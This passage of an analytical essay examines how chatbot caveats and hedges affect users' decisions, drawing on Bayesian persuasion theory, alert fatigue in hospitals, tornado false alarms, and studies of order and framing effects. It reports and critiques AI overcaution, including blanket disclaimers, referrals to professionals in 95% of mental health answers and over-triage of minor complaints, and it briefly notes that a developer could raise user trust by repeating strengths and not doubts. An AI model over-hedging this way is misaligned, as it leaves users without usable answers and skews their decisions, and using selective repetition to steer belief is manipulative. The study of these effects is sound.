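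A model can also over-hedge because its uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors. Poelitz and colleagues calculated the effect of having three models hedge whenever their uncertainty was above its median. The rule would catch 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but it would also hedge 41% to 48% of the right ones. At those rates, the user in the worked example would get between 0.16 and 0.28 per answer by obeying the caveats, compared with 0.20 without any caveats, so the rule might help this user a little or do some harm.

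Extra hedges can fall mostly on right answers even when the model has good reason for doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* reports that removing the subject from a question doubled the share of right answers with a hedge, from 8.2% to 16.4%, while the share of wrong answers with a hedge rose much less. These hedges were reasonable, because a right answer to an incomplete question is partly luck. But the likelihood ratio of a hedge (its rate on right answers divided by its rate on wrong ones) rose from about 0.37 to 0.60, which made a hedge a weaker sign of error on the questions where users most need one.

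Hedging can also make the answer itself worse, which breaks another of the theorem's assumptions. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested a Llama model and a Qwen model with an instruction like one a compliance department might write: avoid definitive claims, and use words like "may" and "could" instead of stating facts directly. Answer quality fell by about 26% in both models. A quality score doesn't translate directly into a user's payoff, but if the gain from a right answer in the worked example fell by the same proportion, from 1 to 0.74, the threshold would rise to just above 0.80. Even the Bayesian user would then stop acting on an answer with a blanket disclaimer, and would get 0 instead of 0.20.

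### Reacting too much and too little

Some people fall between the Bayesian user and the literal user. They take some account of how informative a caveat is, but not the right amount. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studies such people and judges their choices by the correct probabilities. They may overreact, moving further from the prior than Bayes' rule allows, or underreact by not moving far enough.

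People who overreact to information can end up worse off than if they had received none. In Whitmeyer's example, two states are equally likely, and an action gains 20 in the first and loses 30 in the second, so it is worth taking only if the probability of the first state is above 0.6. A message raises the correct probability from 0.5 to 0.5625, which is still too low to justify acting. An overreacting person raises it to 0.625, acts, and loses about 1.9 on average. A chatbot user could make the same mistake by treating a missing caveat as a stronger endorsement than it is. A caveat can cause the opposite mistake. In the table above, when 80% of confident answers carry a caveat, the correct belief after seeing one is 0.78, and a user whose belief falls below 0.75 gives up answers worth acting on. Whitmeyer notes that for any overreacting person, there are decisions in which information causes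 an arbitrarily large loss.

Underreacting to information is safer than overreacting to it. Whitmeyer credits earlier work by Morris and Shin and by Braghieri with showing that a person who underreacts is never worse off with information than without it. At worst, they do what they would have done anyway. People who underreact to caveats therefore lose some of the benefit, but those who overreact can end up worse off than if they had seen no caveats.

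### One caveat for users with different stakes

A developer that wants to avoid over-hedging still has to decide how much doubt justifies a caveat, which depends on the reader. Suppose half of a model's answers are right with probability 0.95, 30% with probability 0.80 and 20% with probability 0.45. Users A and B both gain 1 from relying on a right answer, but A loses 1 from relying on a wrong one and B loses 9. On average, A therefore gains from relying on an answer if its probability of being right is above 0.5, while for B it must be above 0.9.

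| Hedging policy | Bayesian A | Literal A | Bayesian B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caveats | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Caveat on the lowest group | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Caveat on the lower two groups | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Mild caveat on the middle group, strong caveat on the lowest | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Putting a caveat only on the lowest group works for A, who should act on answers in the other two groups. It doesn't help B, who needs answers to be right 90% of the time, because those without a caveat are right 89% of the time. If B assumed that answers without a caveat were safe to act on, and acted, B would lose 0.05 per answer.

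Extending the caveat to the middle group gives B a set of answers that is safe to act on. A Bayesian A knows that answers with a caveat are still right 66% of the time, so A acts on all of them and gets only 0.02 less value than under the first policy. A literal A rejects the whole middle group and gets much less value than with no caveats at all.

Neither policy is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank them. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes the ranking as a partial order because one signal counts as more informative than another only if it is more useful in every decision problem. The developer therefore has to know its audience to choose between the policies. If everyone is Bayesian and payoffs count equally, the wider caveat is better once about 7% of users are like B. If the A users are literal, it is better only when B users make up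 more than 42%.

Two grades of caveat serve both users, as long as A acts on answers with a mild one. If A stops at any caveat, A still gets 0.45. The developer could try to prevent this by stating the stakes in the mild caveat, for example "check this first if a mistake would be serious", so that A can see it isn't meant for them.

More grades can also backfire with people who underreact. In an example from Whitmeyer with the same payoffs as before, a person moves only halfway from the prior to the correct belief. If the message puts the correct probability at either 0 or 0.75, this person still makes the right choice and earns 5 on average. Splitting the 0.75 into 0.625 and 0.875 would make no difference to a Bayesian, but the underreacting person treats 0.625 as 0.5625 and doesn't act, so their average earnings fall to about 4.6. Whitmeyer proves that, with a narrow exception, anyone who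 consistently distorts beliefs will do better with less information in some decision.

### Advice that the user cannot follow

So far the value of not acting has been 0 for everyone. When a caveat tells the user to see a doctor, that 0 is the value of seeing one. Some people can't afford a doctor, live too far from one, or would have to wait months. Suppose their only alternative to following the answer is to leave the problem untreated, which has a value of −2. Acting on an answer that is right with probability μ is still worth 4μ − 3, but that now has to exceed −2 instead of 0, so the threshold for acting falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

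This user should act even on the doubtful answers, which are right 45% of the time. Acting on everything gives an average of 0.20 per answer, as before. If the user obeys the selective caveat instead, the confident answers contribute 0.56 to the average, but the user loses 2 on each of the others, which brings the average down to −0.04. The user would be better off without the caveat, even though it marks exactly the doubtful answers.

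The caveat "See a doctor" does harm here because it gives users an instruction instead of telling them how uncertain the answer is. If the developer told them that the answer was about as likely to be wrong as right, users with a doctor nearby could make an appointment and users without one could follow the answer. The instruction leaves users without a doctor with a decision that the developer made for someone else, and without the information they need to make their own.

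Models adjust their referrals to the reader only slightly. In the mental health study by Flathers and colleagues, models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and in 66% of answers to clinicians about the same cases. The share was a little under 60% when clinicians asked about therapy or medication. Some of the clinicians' referrals may have been to a specialist, but many clinicians who asked for help were presumably told to consult someone like themselves. A referral that appears in 95% of answers gives patients almost no information about whether they need care.

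In a 2026 survey by the health research organization KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A routine referral to a provider leaves them with the same question. *CARE-Bench* includes a chatbot's reply to a vague question about dizziness that combines advice on self-care, advice on when to seek urgent care, and a request for more information. Each part is sensible, but the user still has to work out which one to follow.

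### False alarms in medicine and weather forecasting

Hospitals and weather services have issued warnings on a large scale for decades, and most of those warnings turn out to be unnecessary. Their experience is only an analogy for chatbots, but it shows how people respond when warnings are common.

Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. So clinicians are often right to dismiss an alert, but in some hospitals they also dismiss many they should have followed.

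Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received almost 1.6 million reminders and drug alerts in three and a half years. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. For each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, they were a further 10% less likely to do so. Ignoring a repeat is rational, since it adds no new information. The drop in acceptance as reminders became more numerous is harder to explain that way, unless clinicians who got more reminders also got less useful ones, which these records can't rule out. Responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, so the clinicians didn't seem to be simply getting used to them.

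A randomized trial by Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, gives stronger evidence. Nine Dutch intensive care units adopted, in random order, a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Among the 9,887 patients analysed, doctors gave 12% fewer of these combinations after adjustment for differences between units and patients (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so part of the effect may come from introducing alerts to the other four. The trial also counted drug combinations, not injuries. It is still good evidence that a short list of well-chosen warnings can change what experts do.

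For the general public, the best-studied case is the American tornado warning. About three in four of these warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared areas of the United States between 1986 and 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of warnings that were false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

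Casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings, and surveys have found conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of severe weather and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, though they urge "significant caution" in interpreting the result. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 residents of the Southeast online and found no such relationship. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they had taken action.

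Both surveys found that people don't know how often their local warnings are wrong. In Trainor and colleagues' sample, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 out of 10. The Bayesian explanation for a cry-wolf effect requires people to know the warning policy, which these respondents don't. If false alarms do make people less responsive, they must do so in some other way, perhaps by gradually reducing trust.

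A high false-alarm ratio also doesn't mean there are too many warnings. After a tornado warning, the chance of a tornado is about one in four, and going to the basement takes little time. By the threshold rule, sheltering is worthwhile if the burden is less than a quarter of the harm it would prevent when a tornado comes. Following a chatbot's caveat can be more burdensome, because the user may have to give up a useful answer or pay for a medical appointment.

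### Is too much caution the safer error?

Many people would accept all of this and still prefer a model that hedges too much, because a missing caveat could lead to someone's death, which is far worse than wasting an afternoon over a needless one. *Position* (2025), a paper that criticizes overcautious health answers, states this objection as "over-cautious behavior minimizes harm at scale".

The action threshold already allows for unequal harms, and the objection is correct only when the stakes are high enough. Suppose all users take caveats literally, and some would lose 100 from acting on a wrong answer while the rest would lose 3. The first group should never act, because even the confident answers are wrong 5% of the time. If that group makes up more than about a sixth of users, a blanket disclaimer is better on average than a selective caveat. If its members would lose 30 instead of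 100, the group would have to make up more than about 59% of users. Heavy caution may therefore be the right policy for questions about overdoses or chest pain, but it is much harder to justify for questions about mild dizziness.

The calculation assumes that users obey the disclaimer and that not acting is safe. The record of drug alerts casts doubt on the first assumption. The second fails for people who have no doctor. According to *Position*, it also fails for people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, because repeated warnings can feed their cycle of worry and reassurance-seeking. *CARE-Bench* points out that needless referrals also add to demand on crowded emergency services, which can harm other people.

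More caution in mild cases also does not mean fewer mistakes in serious ones. *CARE-Bench* cites a study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, which recommended too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home and too little in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that strong models both recommend unnecessary care and miss needed care, and that their advice changes with clinically irrelevant changes in wording. A developer could reduce missed emergencies by making every recommendation more cautious, but the tool would then send even more people with minor complaints to hospital.

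The tornado study found that false alarms led to about as many casualties as longer advance notice prevented, which suggests that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes.

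## Whether the caveat comes first or last

In OpenAI's approved reply to the dizzy user, the doubt about the cause comes first and the advice to see a doctor comes last. The model could instead start with the advice to see a doctor and end with the common, harmless explanation. Both versions contain the same information, so a Bayesian user would reach the same belief from either, but the order may change what real readers believe.

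### Why order should not matter

Suppose an answer contains a reassurance, such as "this is very common", and a caveat. Let r be the likelihood ratio of the reassurance and c that of the caveat. A Bayesian user multiplies the prior odds by each in turn:

posterior odds = prior odds × r × c = prior odds × c × r

Multiplying the two messages' likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order, so the order of the messages makes no difference. If the messages overlap, perhaps because both rest on the same symptom, the user has to work out the second ratio given the first message. The product is still the likelihood ratio of the pair, so order still doesn't matter.

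The proof assumes that the user applies Bayes' rule, reads both messages and learns nothing from the order itself. Any of these assumptions can fail.

### Readers with a systematic bias

De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, extend the theory of persuasion to receivers who make consistent mistakes. They describe a mistake with a distortion function, which maps the belief Bayes' rule would give to the belief the receiver actually forms. The function can depend on the prior, but not on what else the sender might have written. They prove that an updating rule has such a function exactly when messages with the same likelihood ratios always lead to the same belief.

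The concave envelope still gives the sender's best policy for these receivers. The sender plots its payoff at the distorted belief against the correct posterior, then draws the envelope as before. A biased receiver is not always easier to steer than a Bayesian one. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, among rules whose distortion can be inverted, none is better for the sender than another in every decision problem.

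One such receiver is the conservative updater, who moves only part of the way from the old belief to the correct one:

new belief = bias × old belief + (1 − bias) × belief under Bayes' rule

*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) studies what happens when such a receiver gets several messages and applies the bias after each one. Suppose a user starts with a belief of 0.50 and has a bias of 0.5. The reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the caveat 1/4, so they cancel out and a Bayesian would end at 0.50.

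The user starts with a belief of 0.50 and, after each message, moves halfway to the value Bayes' rule gives. If the reassurance comes first, Bayes' rule gives 0.80, so the user moves to 0.65. The caveat should then lower the belief to 0.32, but the user stops at 0.48. If the caveat comes first, the user moves to 0.35 and ends at 0.52. The last message has more effect because the first has already moved the belief in the opposite direction. A caveat should lower a Bayesian's belief by 0.30 from 0.50 but by 0.33 from 0.65, and the user makes half of each move.

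This recency effect is small. It changes the decision only for users with a threshold between 0.48 and 0.52, who would lose about as much from a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one. With these two messages, the gap never exceeds about four percentage points, whatever the user's level of bias. Stronger messages widen the gap, and with ratios of 19 and 1/19, the user ends at 0.42 or 0.58. But the unprompted hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* had a ratio of only about 0.45, and pairing such a hedge with a reassurance of the same strength would leave a gap of less than one point.

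### Biases that leave order irrelevant

A reader can be biased without being sensitive to order. For example, a reader who under-reacts to evidence might take the square root of every likelihood ratio. A reassurance with a ratio of 4 then counts as 2, a caveat with a ratio of 1/4 counts as 1/2, and they still cancel out in either order.

This rule is an example of what the economist Martin Cripps calls divisible updating. A person with a divisible rule in effect converts the belief to a different scale, applies Bayes' rule there and converts the result back. When two messages arrive in turn, converting back after the first and converting again before the second cancel out. That leaves two ordinary Bayesian steps on the other scale, so the order of the messages doesn't affect the final belief.

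*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) proves that a sender facing a divisible updater can achieve the same payoffs with one message as with two, whatever the decision. Kobayashi also conjectured the converse, that under any other updating rule with a distortion function, the achievable payoffs differ between one message and two in some decision. Azrieli and Das credit Kobayashi, and separately Yang and Yang, with showing that divisibility is the key property.

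A rule that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980 shows where sensitivity to order can come from. It puts one exponent on the old odds and another on the likelihood ratio:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

After two messages, the first likelihood ratio has the exponent α × β and the second has β. The last message therefore has more influence if α is below 1, a mistake known as base-rate neglect, and the first has more if α is above 1. If α equals 1, order has no effect, however badly the person misjudges the strength of each message.

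| Reader | Belief if the caveat is last | Belief if the caveat is first |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Takes the square root of each ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conservative, one judgement after reading everything | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conservative, bias applied after each message | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Conservative, pulled back to the starting belief each time | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Neglects the prior (α = 0.5, β = 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
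| Overweights the prior (α = 1.5, β = 1) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The three conservative readers in the table have the same bias and differ only in when and how they apply it. Azrieli and Das point out that order effects vanish if the reader updates correctly throughout and applies the bias once, at the end. They prefer the version that applies the bias after each message, but they mention an experiment in which many people's beliefs did not fit it, because the previous belief alone didn't determine the next one. A chatbot answer takes seconds to read, so a user may well form a single judgement at the end. Step-by-step updating is more plausible over a conversation of many turns.

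### Splitting and repeating a message

Besides choosing an order, a developer that knows users are conservative can spread information over several messages, repeat it, and decide whether to continue after seeing how the first message turned out. None of this would help with a Bayesian user, because a single message can achieve whatever a sequence can.

Azrieli and Das show that a sender with the same aims as the receiver gains from sending a sequence of messages rather than just one exactly when the best single message leaves the receiver worse off than full information would. They assume that the receiver never becomes completely certain, but gets as close to certainty as the sender likes if the sender keeps revealing the truth.

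The cautious user from the worked example, with a threshold of 0.9, illustrates this. If the user is Bayesian, they get 0.35 per answer from honest caveats. If they are conservative, with a bias of 0.5, an answer without a caveat raises their belief only from 0.80 to 0.875, so they never act and get 0. If the model also gives an explicit statement of high confidence in the answer, their belief rises to about 0.91, so they act and get the full 0.35.

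Repeating a caveat can also make it effective. Suppose a user's threshold for acting is 0.75, and each caveat moves them only a tenth of the way towards the correct belief. One honest caveat lowers their belief from 0.80 to 0.765, so they still act. A second, at the end of the answer, lowers it to about 0.73, and they no longer act.

Other people make the opposite mistake of counting a repeated caveat as new evidence. De Clippel and Zhang discuss this error, called correlation neglect, as one that no distortion function can describe. Suppose a user would lose only 0.5 from a wrong answer, and so should act when their confidence in the answer is above one third. One caveat correctly lowers their confidence to 0.45. If they treat the same caveat at the top and bottom of an answer as two independent warnings, their confidence falls to 0.14 and they ignore an answer worth acting on. A developer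 that wants the caveat in both places could word the second as a reminder of the first, which might make double counting less likely.

Self-interested senders can exploit repetition. In one of Azrieli and Das's examples, the sender wants the receiver's belief to be as high as possible, and the receiver starts at 0.50 with a bias of 0.5. The sender reveals the truth and repeats it only if it is good news. The receiver's belief ends at 0.25 after bad news and 0.875 after good news, an average of 0.56. No single message could raise the average above 0.50. A developer that wanted trust could do the same by mentioning each doubt once and each strength several times, without writing anything false.

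They find a similar gain when the sender wants one of two actions regardless of the truth, as the prosecutor does. With a prior of 0.25 and a bias of 0.5, the best single investigation convicts a third of defendants. But even after conclusive evidence of innocence, the conservative judge assigns guilt a probability of 0.125. The prosecutor can therefore run more tests that are slightly unreliable and wait for enough false results to push the judge's belief past 0.5. Because the judge is cautious, no sequence of tests can convict more than 62.5% of defendants.

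Azrieli and Das study receivers who never become certain but eventually learn. They prove that the sender gains in every such two-action problem if and only if the receiver's updating rule is "weakly Bayes plausible". For a right-or-wrong question, this means the possible messages cannot all push the receiver's belief in the same direction. The conservative updater satisfies this condition.

Repeating a warning can also benefit a developer who can commit to a policy and is biased towards caution, like the developer in Crawford and Sobel's game. The developer's best single policy is to reveal every risk exactly, whether the user is Bayesian or conservative. With a conservative user, the developer then gains by repeating the warning when the risk is at its highest, because the first warning leaves the user less cautious than the developer wants.

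Splitting a message can hurt the sender. In Kobayashi's example, a judge has a prior of 0.3 and the same conservative bias. With the best single message, the judge convicts about 43% of defendants. The prosecutor does worse by releasing a weaker version of the evidence first and more later. Each step pulls the judge back towards the previous belief, so two partial messages can move the judge less than one complete message.

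### Primacy and recency in people

The conservative updater gives most weight to what comes last, but psychologists have found many cases in which the first item matters most. In Solomon Asch's 1946 experiment, people who heard a list of a stranger's traits that began with "intelligent" and ended with "envious" formed a better impression of the stranger than people who heard the same list in reverse.

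Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model accounts for both patterns. In the model, bad news lowers a high belief more than a low one, so people who revise their belief after each piece of mixed evidence end up closer to the last piece. People who judge only once, after a short and simple series, anchor on the first piece and adjust too little for the rest.

*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Allahverdyan and Galstyan, 2014) reviews experiments on persuasion, memory and inference. People usually give more weight to the last message (recency) when researchers ask for a judgement soon after it, but tend to give more weight to the first (primacy) after a longer delay. Primacy also appears when people pay less attention to later items, and some studies found recency once attention was balanced. But one study still found primacy when researchers took special care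 to keep attention from fading.

Confirmation bias need not give the first message more influence than the last, although many psychologists use it to explain primacy. They argue that the first message shapes an opinion and people then resist whatever contradicts it. In Allahverdyan and Galstyan's model, however, an agent that ignores opinions too far from its own still ends up closer to the last opinion it hears. An undecided agent that hears a firm "no" and then an equally firm "yes" finishes at 0.53 in favour of yes.

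These findings support different placements for a caveat. The ending of an answer about dizziness may sway someone who reads it all and decides at once, but the opening may sway someone who skims the second half or decides next week whether to book an appointment.

Developers might use simulated users to test whether a caveat should come first or last, but the order of information also affects language models. Cheng and colleagues had models act as the court in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, and presented the evidence in three rounds. Conviction rates were higher when the evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first, even when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating. They interpret this as a primacy effect, although the two groups of simulated judges had seen different evidence in the first two rounds. Simulated users that give more weight to early information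 would be a poor guide to how people respond to caveats if those people are influenced more by what they read last.

### AI summaries before and after reviews

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order with AI-generated text in *First Impressions*. They asked 278 people in the United States to judge four products on Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw the product description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. After each stage, participants rated their attitude to the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend, both on five-point scales.

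The summaries and the reviews could each be positive or negative. To make matching summaries, the researchers took Amazon's own summaries and reversed their judgements, so that a fast autofocus became a slow one. Every participant saw all four combinations, each for a different product.

The researchers measured how far each source, summary or review, moved ratings in the direction it favored. In the preregistered analysis, which pooled summaries and reviews, ratings moved further when the summary came first, by 0.250 points for attitude and 0.221 for purchase intent (standard error 0.050 for both). In an exploratory analysis, the difference came from the summaries, while reviews moved ratings about equally in either position.

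The coefficients from a separate model of the summaries' influence give the average shifts below, for a participant with an average rating beforehand.

| AI summary | Attitude, summary first | Attitude, summary second | Purchase intent, summary first | Purchase intent, summary second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Most of the order effect comes from the negative summaries, which are more like caveats than the positive ones are. The positive summaries may have added little if the product descriptions had already made a good impression.

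Wang and colleagues measured how much belief shifted immediately after each source, not where people ended up, so their measure doesn't establish their conclusion that people anchor on whatever they read first. A Bayesian's shifts can also depend on order, even though the final belief is the same whichever message comes first. Starting from 0.50, a message with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the belief by 0.30, and a second, independent message with the same ratio raises it by only 0.14.

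Order may have mattered for summaries and not for reviews because a summary adds little for someone who has just read some of the reviews, while reviews still add detail for someone who has read only the summary. When the two sources conflicted, reviews moved attitudes about 0.7 points more than summaries did, so reading the summary first did not stop people from changing their minds.

The experiment tested summaries rather than caveats. Its participants read a summary and a set of reviews from different sources and rated the product between the two, whereas a caveat is part of the answer it qualifies, and nobody asks the user for a rating partway through. A direct test would give two groups the same answer, with the caveat at the top for one and at the bottom for the other, and compare their beliefs and decisions after they finished reading. It would have to observe decisions instead of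 asking people what influenced them, because participants in this experiment ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had the larger influence in about 27%.

### Readers who stop early

The caveat's position matters much more if people don't finish reading. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center finding that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears above them. Chatbot users may likewise stop reading once they have what looks like an answer.

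In the worked example, suppose the model puts its honest caveats at the end and a share s of users stop before reaching them. A Bayesian who stops early knows a caveat may have followed, so their belief stays at 0.80. That is above the threshold of 0.75, so they act on everything and get 0.20. The average value across all Bayesian users is therefore 0.56 − 0.36s. If half of them stop early, the caveats lose half their benefit.

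Putting the caveat last does more harm to a user who forgets that one could follow. This user treats every answer as if it had no caveat and believes it with probability 0.95. If they would lose 9 from a mistake, they act on all 1,000 answers, including the 200 wrong ones, and lose an average of 1.00 per answer. With the caveat at the top, they would gain 0.35 per answer. This effect is far larger than the few points of belief that separate the two orders for a conservative updater.

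Opening with the caveat has a smaller drawback. Some users will stop at the caveat and never read the answer, and a long preamble takes time to read. A user who would lose only 0.5 from a mistake gives up just 0.05 per answer by stopping at every caveat, the same as a literal user. A caveat that could change the decision should therefore come before the advice it qualifies when mistakes are serious, but it can follow when they are minor.

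### Position as a message

Readers may also take the order as a sign of what the writer thinks is important. If they are right, the order is itself evidence, and a Bayesian would update on it as well as on what the text says.

Suppose the model still puts caveats on all 300 doubtful answers, but opens with the caveat on 60% of the wrong ones and only 30% of the right ones. Opening with the caveat then adds a likelihood ratio of one half for the answer being right. The answer is right with probability 0.29 if the caveat comes first and 0.59 if it comes last. If the caveat's position were fixed, the probability would be 0.45. A user who loses 1 from a mistake can now act on the answers that end with a caveat, which raises the user's expected value from 0.63 to 0.66. To do this, the model would need some way to tell which of its doubtful answers are more likely to be wrong.

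If a developer's template puts every caveat at the top, a caveat's position doesn't indicate how serious the doubt is. A user who still took an opening caveat as a sign of serious doubt, and applied the same ratio of one half to the odds that the answer is right, would give it a probability of 0.29 instead of 0.45. A user who acts only when that probability is at least one third would then reject answers they should have acted on.

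## The same doubt in different words

Once a developer has decided when its model should add a caveat and where in the answer to put it, the developer still has to choose the words. "I'm not sure, but it seems", "It isn't clear, but it seems" and "Confidence: 45%" could all express the same doubt. A Bayesian user who knew the hedging policy would treat them alike if the model would use each one for the same set of answers, but real users respond to them differently.

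### Framing and signalling

Dütting and colleagues separate framing, which the sender chooses before learning the state, from signals, whose probability depends on the state. In their running example, a clothing brand's slogan for a whole line of products is framing, and the discount it sets for each product according to quality is a signal.

In the model, the framing determines the receiver's prior, which may differ from the true one. The sender can choose among framings but can't change what prior each one produces. The receiver then applies Bayes' rule to the signal as usual. When the state is whether an answer is right, this gives

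posterior odds = odds set by the wording × likelihood ratio of the caveat

The sender's payoff still depends on how often answers are actually right, which no wording can change.

A chatbot's signalling policy is its hedging policy. A standard phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" is framing, because the developer picks it before anyone asks a question. The comparison is inexact because customers see the slogan with every product, while users see the hedging phrase only on hedged answers. The phrase changes users' starting belief only for those answers, but the same formula applies to them.

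Framing could also change how much people care about an outcome, rather than how likely they think it is. To support their choice to model beliefs, Dütting and colleagues cite an experiment in which people played the same game differently depending on whether it was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The experimenters attributed the difference to a change in what players expected of each other, not in what they wanted.

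### How a small change of wording can flip a decision

Dütting and colleagues illustrate the power of framing with a version of the prosecutor and the judge. The prosecutor has a fixed policy of recommending conviction for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones. (Their text swaps the two groups, but their figures fit only this version.) The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5.

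If the judge's prior for guilt is 0.33, a recommendation to convict raises it to

0.33 / (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5) = 0.496

The judge therefore acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's choice of words moves the prior to one third, the same recommendation raises it to exactly 0.5, and the judge follows every recommendation to convict. The conviction rate rises from 0 to about 0.66, although the defendants and the evidence are the same.

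Such jumps are normal under a fixed policy. Dütting and colleagues prove that, for almost any choice of payoffs, the sender's payoff jumps at some prior if at least one signal can occur in every state. A caveat meets this condition if it can appear on both right and wrong answers.

The blame-averse developer from the worked example faces the same problem. Its caveat leaves the user exactly at the 0.75 threshold for acting. If a friendlier phrase raised the user's starting belief from 0.80 to 0.81, their belief after a caveat would be 0.76, and they would act on all 1,000 answers instead of 250. The developer would lose everything it gained from its caveats, while the user would get 0.20 per answer either way.

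How much the wording matters depends on how informative the caveat is. The table shows when the user with a threshold of 0.75 stops distinguishing between answers with and without a caveat. For simplicity, we assume that the wording changes the starting belief for both kinds of answer.

| Hedging policy | User acts on no answers if the prior is below | User acts on every answer if the prior is above |
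|---|---|---|
| Caveat on doubtful answers only | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Blame-averse policy | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Hedging rates measured in *Wrong with Confidence* | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Blanket disclaimer | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With selective caveats, the user would make the best decisions as long as the wording left them with a prior between 0.39 and 0.94. That range is much narrower with the weaker hedges of real models. With a blanket disclaimer, the user's decision depends entirely on the prior the wording produces.

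### Finding the best wording

A developer with a short list of standard phrases can estimate the prior that each one produces and calculate which phrase works best. Searching all possible priors is much harder. Dütting and colleagues prove that, under a fixed signalling policy, no algorithm can reliably get close to the best prior in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision required. The proof assumes that P is not equal to NP, as most computer scientists believe. The result holds even if the sender can produce any prior and knows exactly which words produce it. The same prior has to work after every possible signal, and a change that helps after one signal may hurt after another.

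This difficulty arises in problems with many states, signals and actions, such as diagnosing a symptom with dozens of possible causes. But if the only question is whether an answer is right, the prior is a single number with a few switching points, like those in the table, so the developer can check them all.

The problem becomes easier if the sender can change its signalling policy along with the wording. Dütting and colleagues prove that the sender's best payoff then changes continuously with the receiver's prior, as long as the prior gives every state some probability, so a small change in belief changes the payoff only slightly. In the judge example, a prosecutor who faces a prior of 0.33 can recommend conviction for about 49% of innocent defendants instead of 50%, and the judge will convict 66% of defendants. Similarly, if the user's prior rises to 0.81, the blame-averse developer can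 put caveats on 58% of the confident answers instead of 64%. The user then ignores about 707 of 1,000 answers, down from 750.

A developer that rewrites its standard hedge but keeps the same rule for using it therefore takes a risk, because the rule may depend on the belief that the old phrase produced. This matters more because nobody can predict a phrase's effect exactly. Dütting and colleagues suggest using language models to predict how people will react to a framing, but their tests are preliminary. If the developer designs the phrase and the rule together and leaves a small margin, its loss from a wrong prediction is at most proportional to the error, whereas a fixed rule provides no such limit.

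### From words to numbers

Whatever phrase the developer chooses, users have to work out how much doubt it expresses. The best evidence on this comes from research on official reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a range of probabilities to each of its standard phrases, such as less than 33% for "unlikely" and more than 90% for "very likely". *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the public reads these phrases as intended, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages.

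The psychologist David Budescu describes the method in a later paper for the panel, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016). Almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from the reports and gave a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound for the probability each sentence expressed. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Random misreading would produce some of this pattern, since someone who misjudges a phrase that means 95% has more room to guess too low than too high.

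Whatever the cause, such readings can change decisions. Suppose a chatbot says an answer is "very likely" right, meaning 95%, and the user takes this to mean 80%. A user who needs 90% confidence to act won't act, and so misses the 0.35 per answer that selective caveats would have provided in the worked example. Conversely, a user who needs only one third might act on an answer that the chatbot calls "unlikely" to be right.

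The average reading also doesn't show how people differ. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews have found that individuals are fairly consistent in how they interpret a phrase but differ widely from one another. One person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Other studies have found that the same person's reading can change with the context. *Verbal probabilities* notes that a reading can depend on how severe or memorable a hazard's consequences are.

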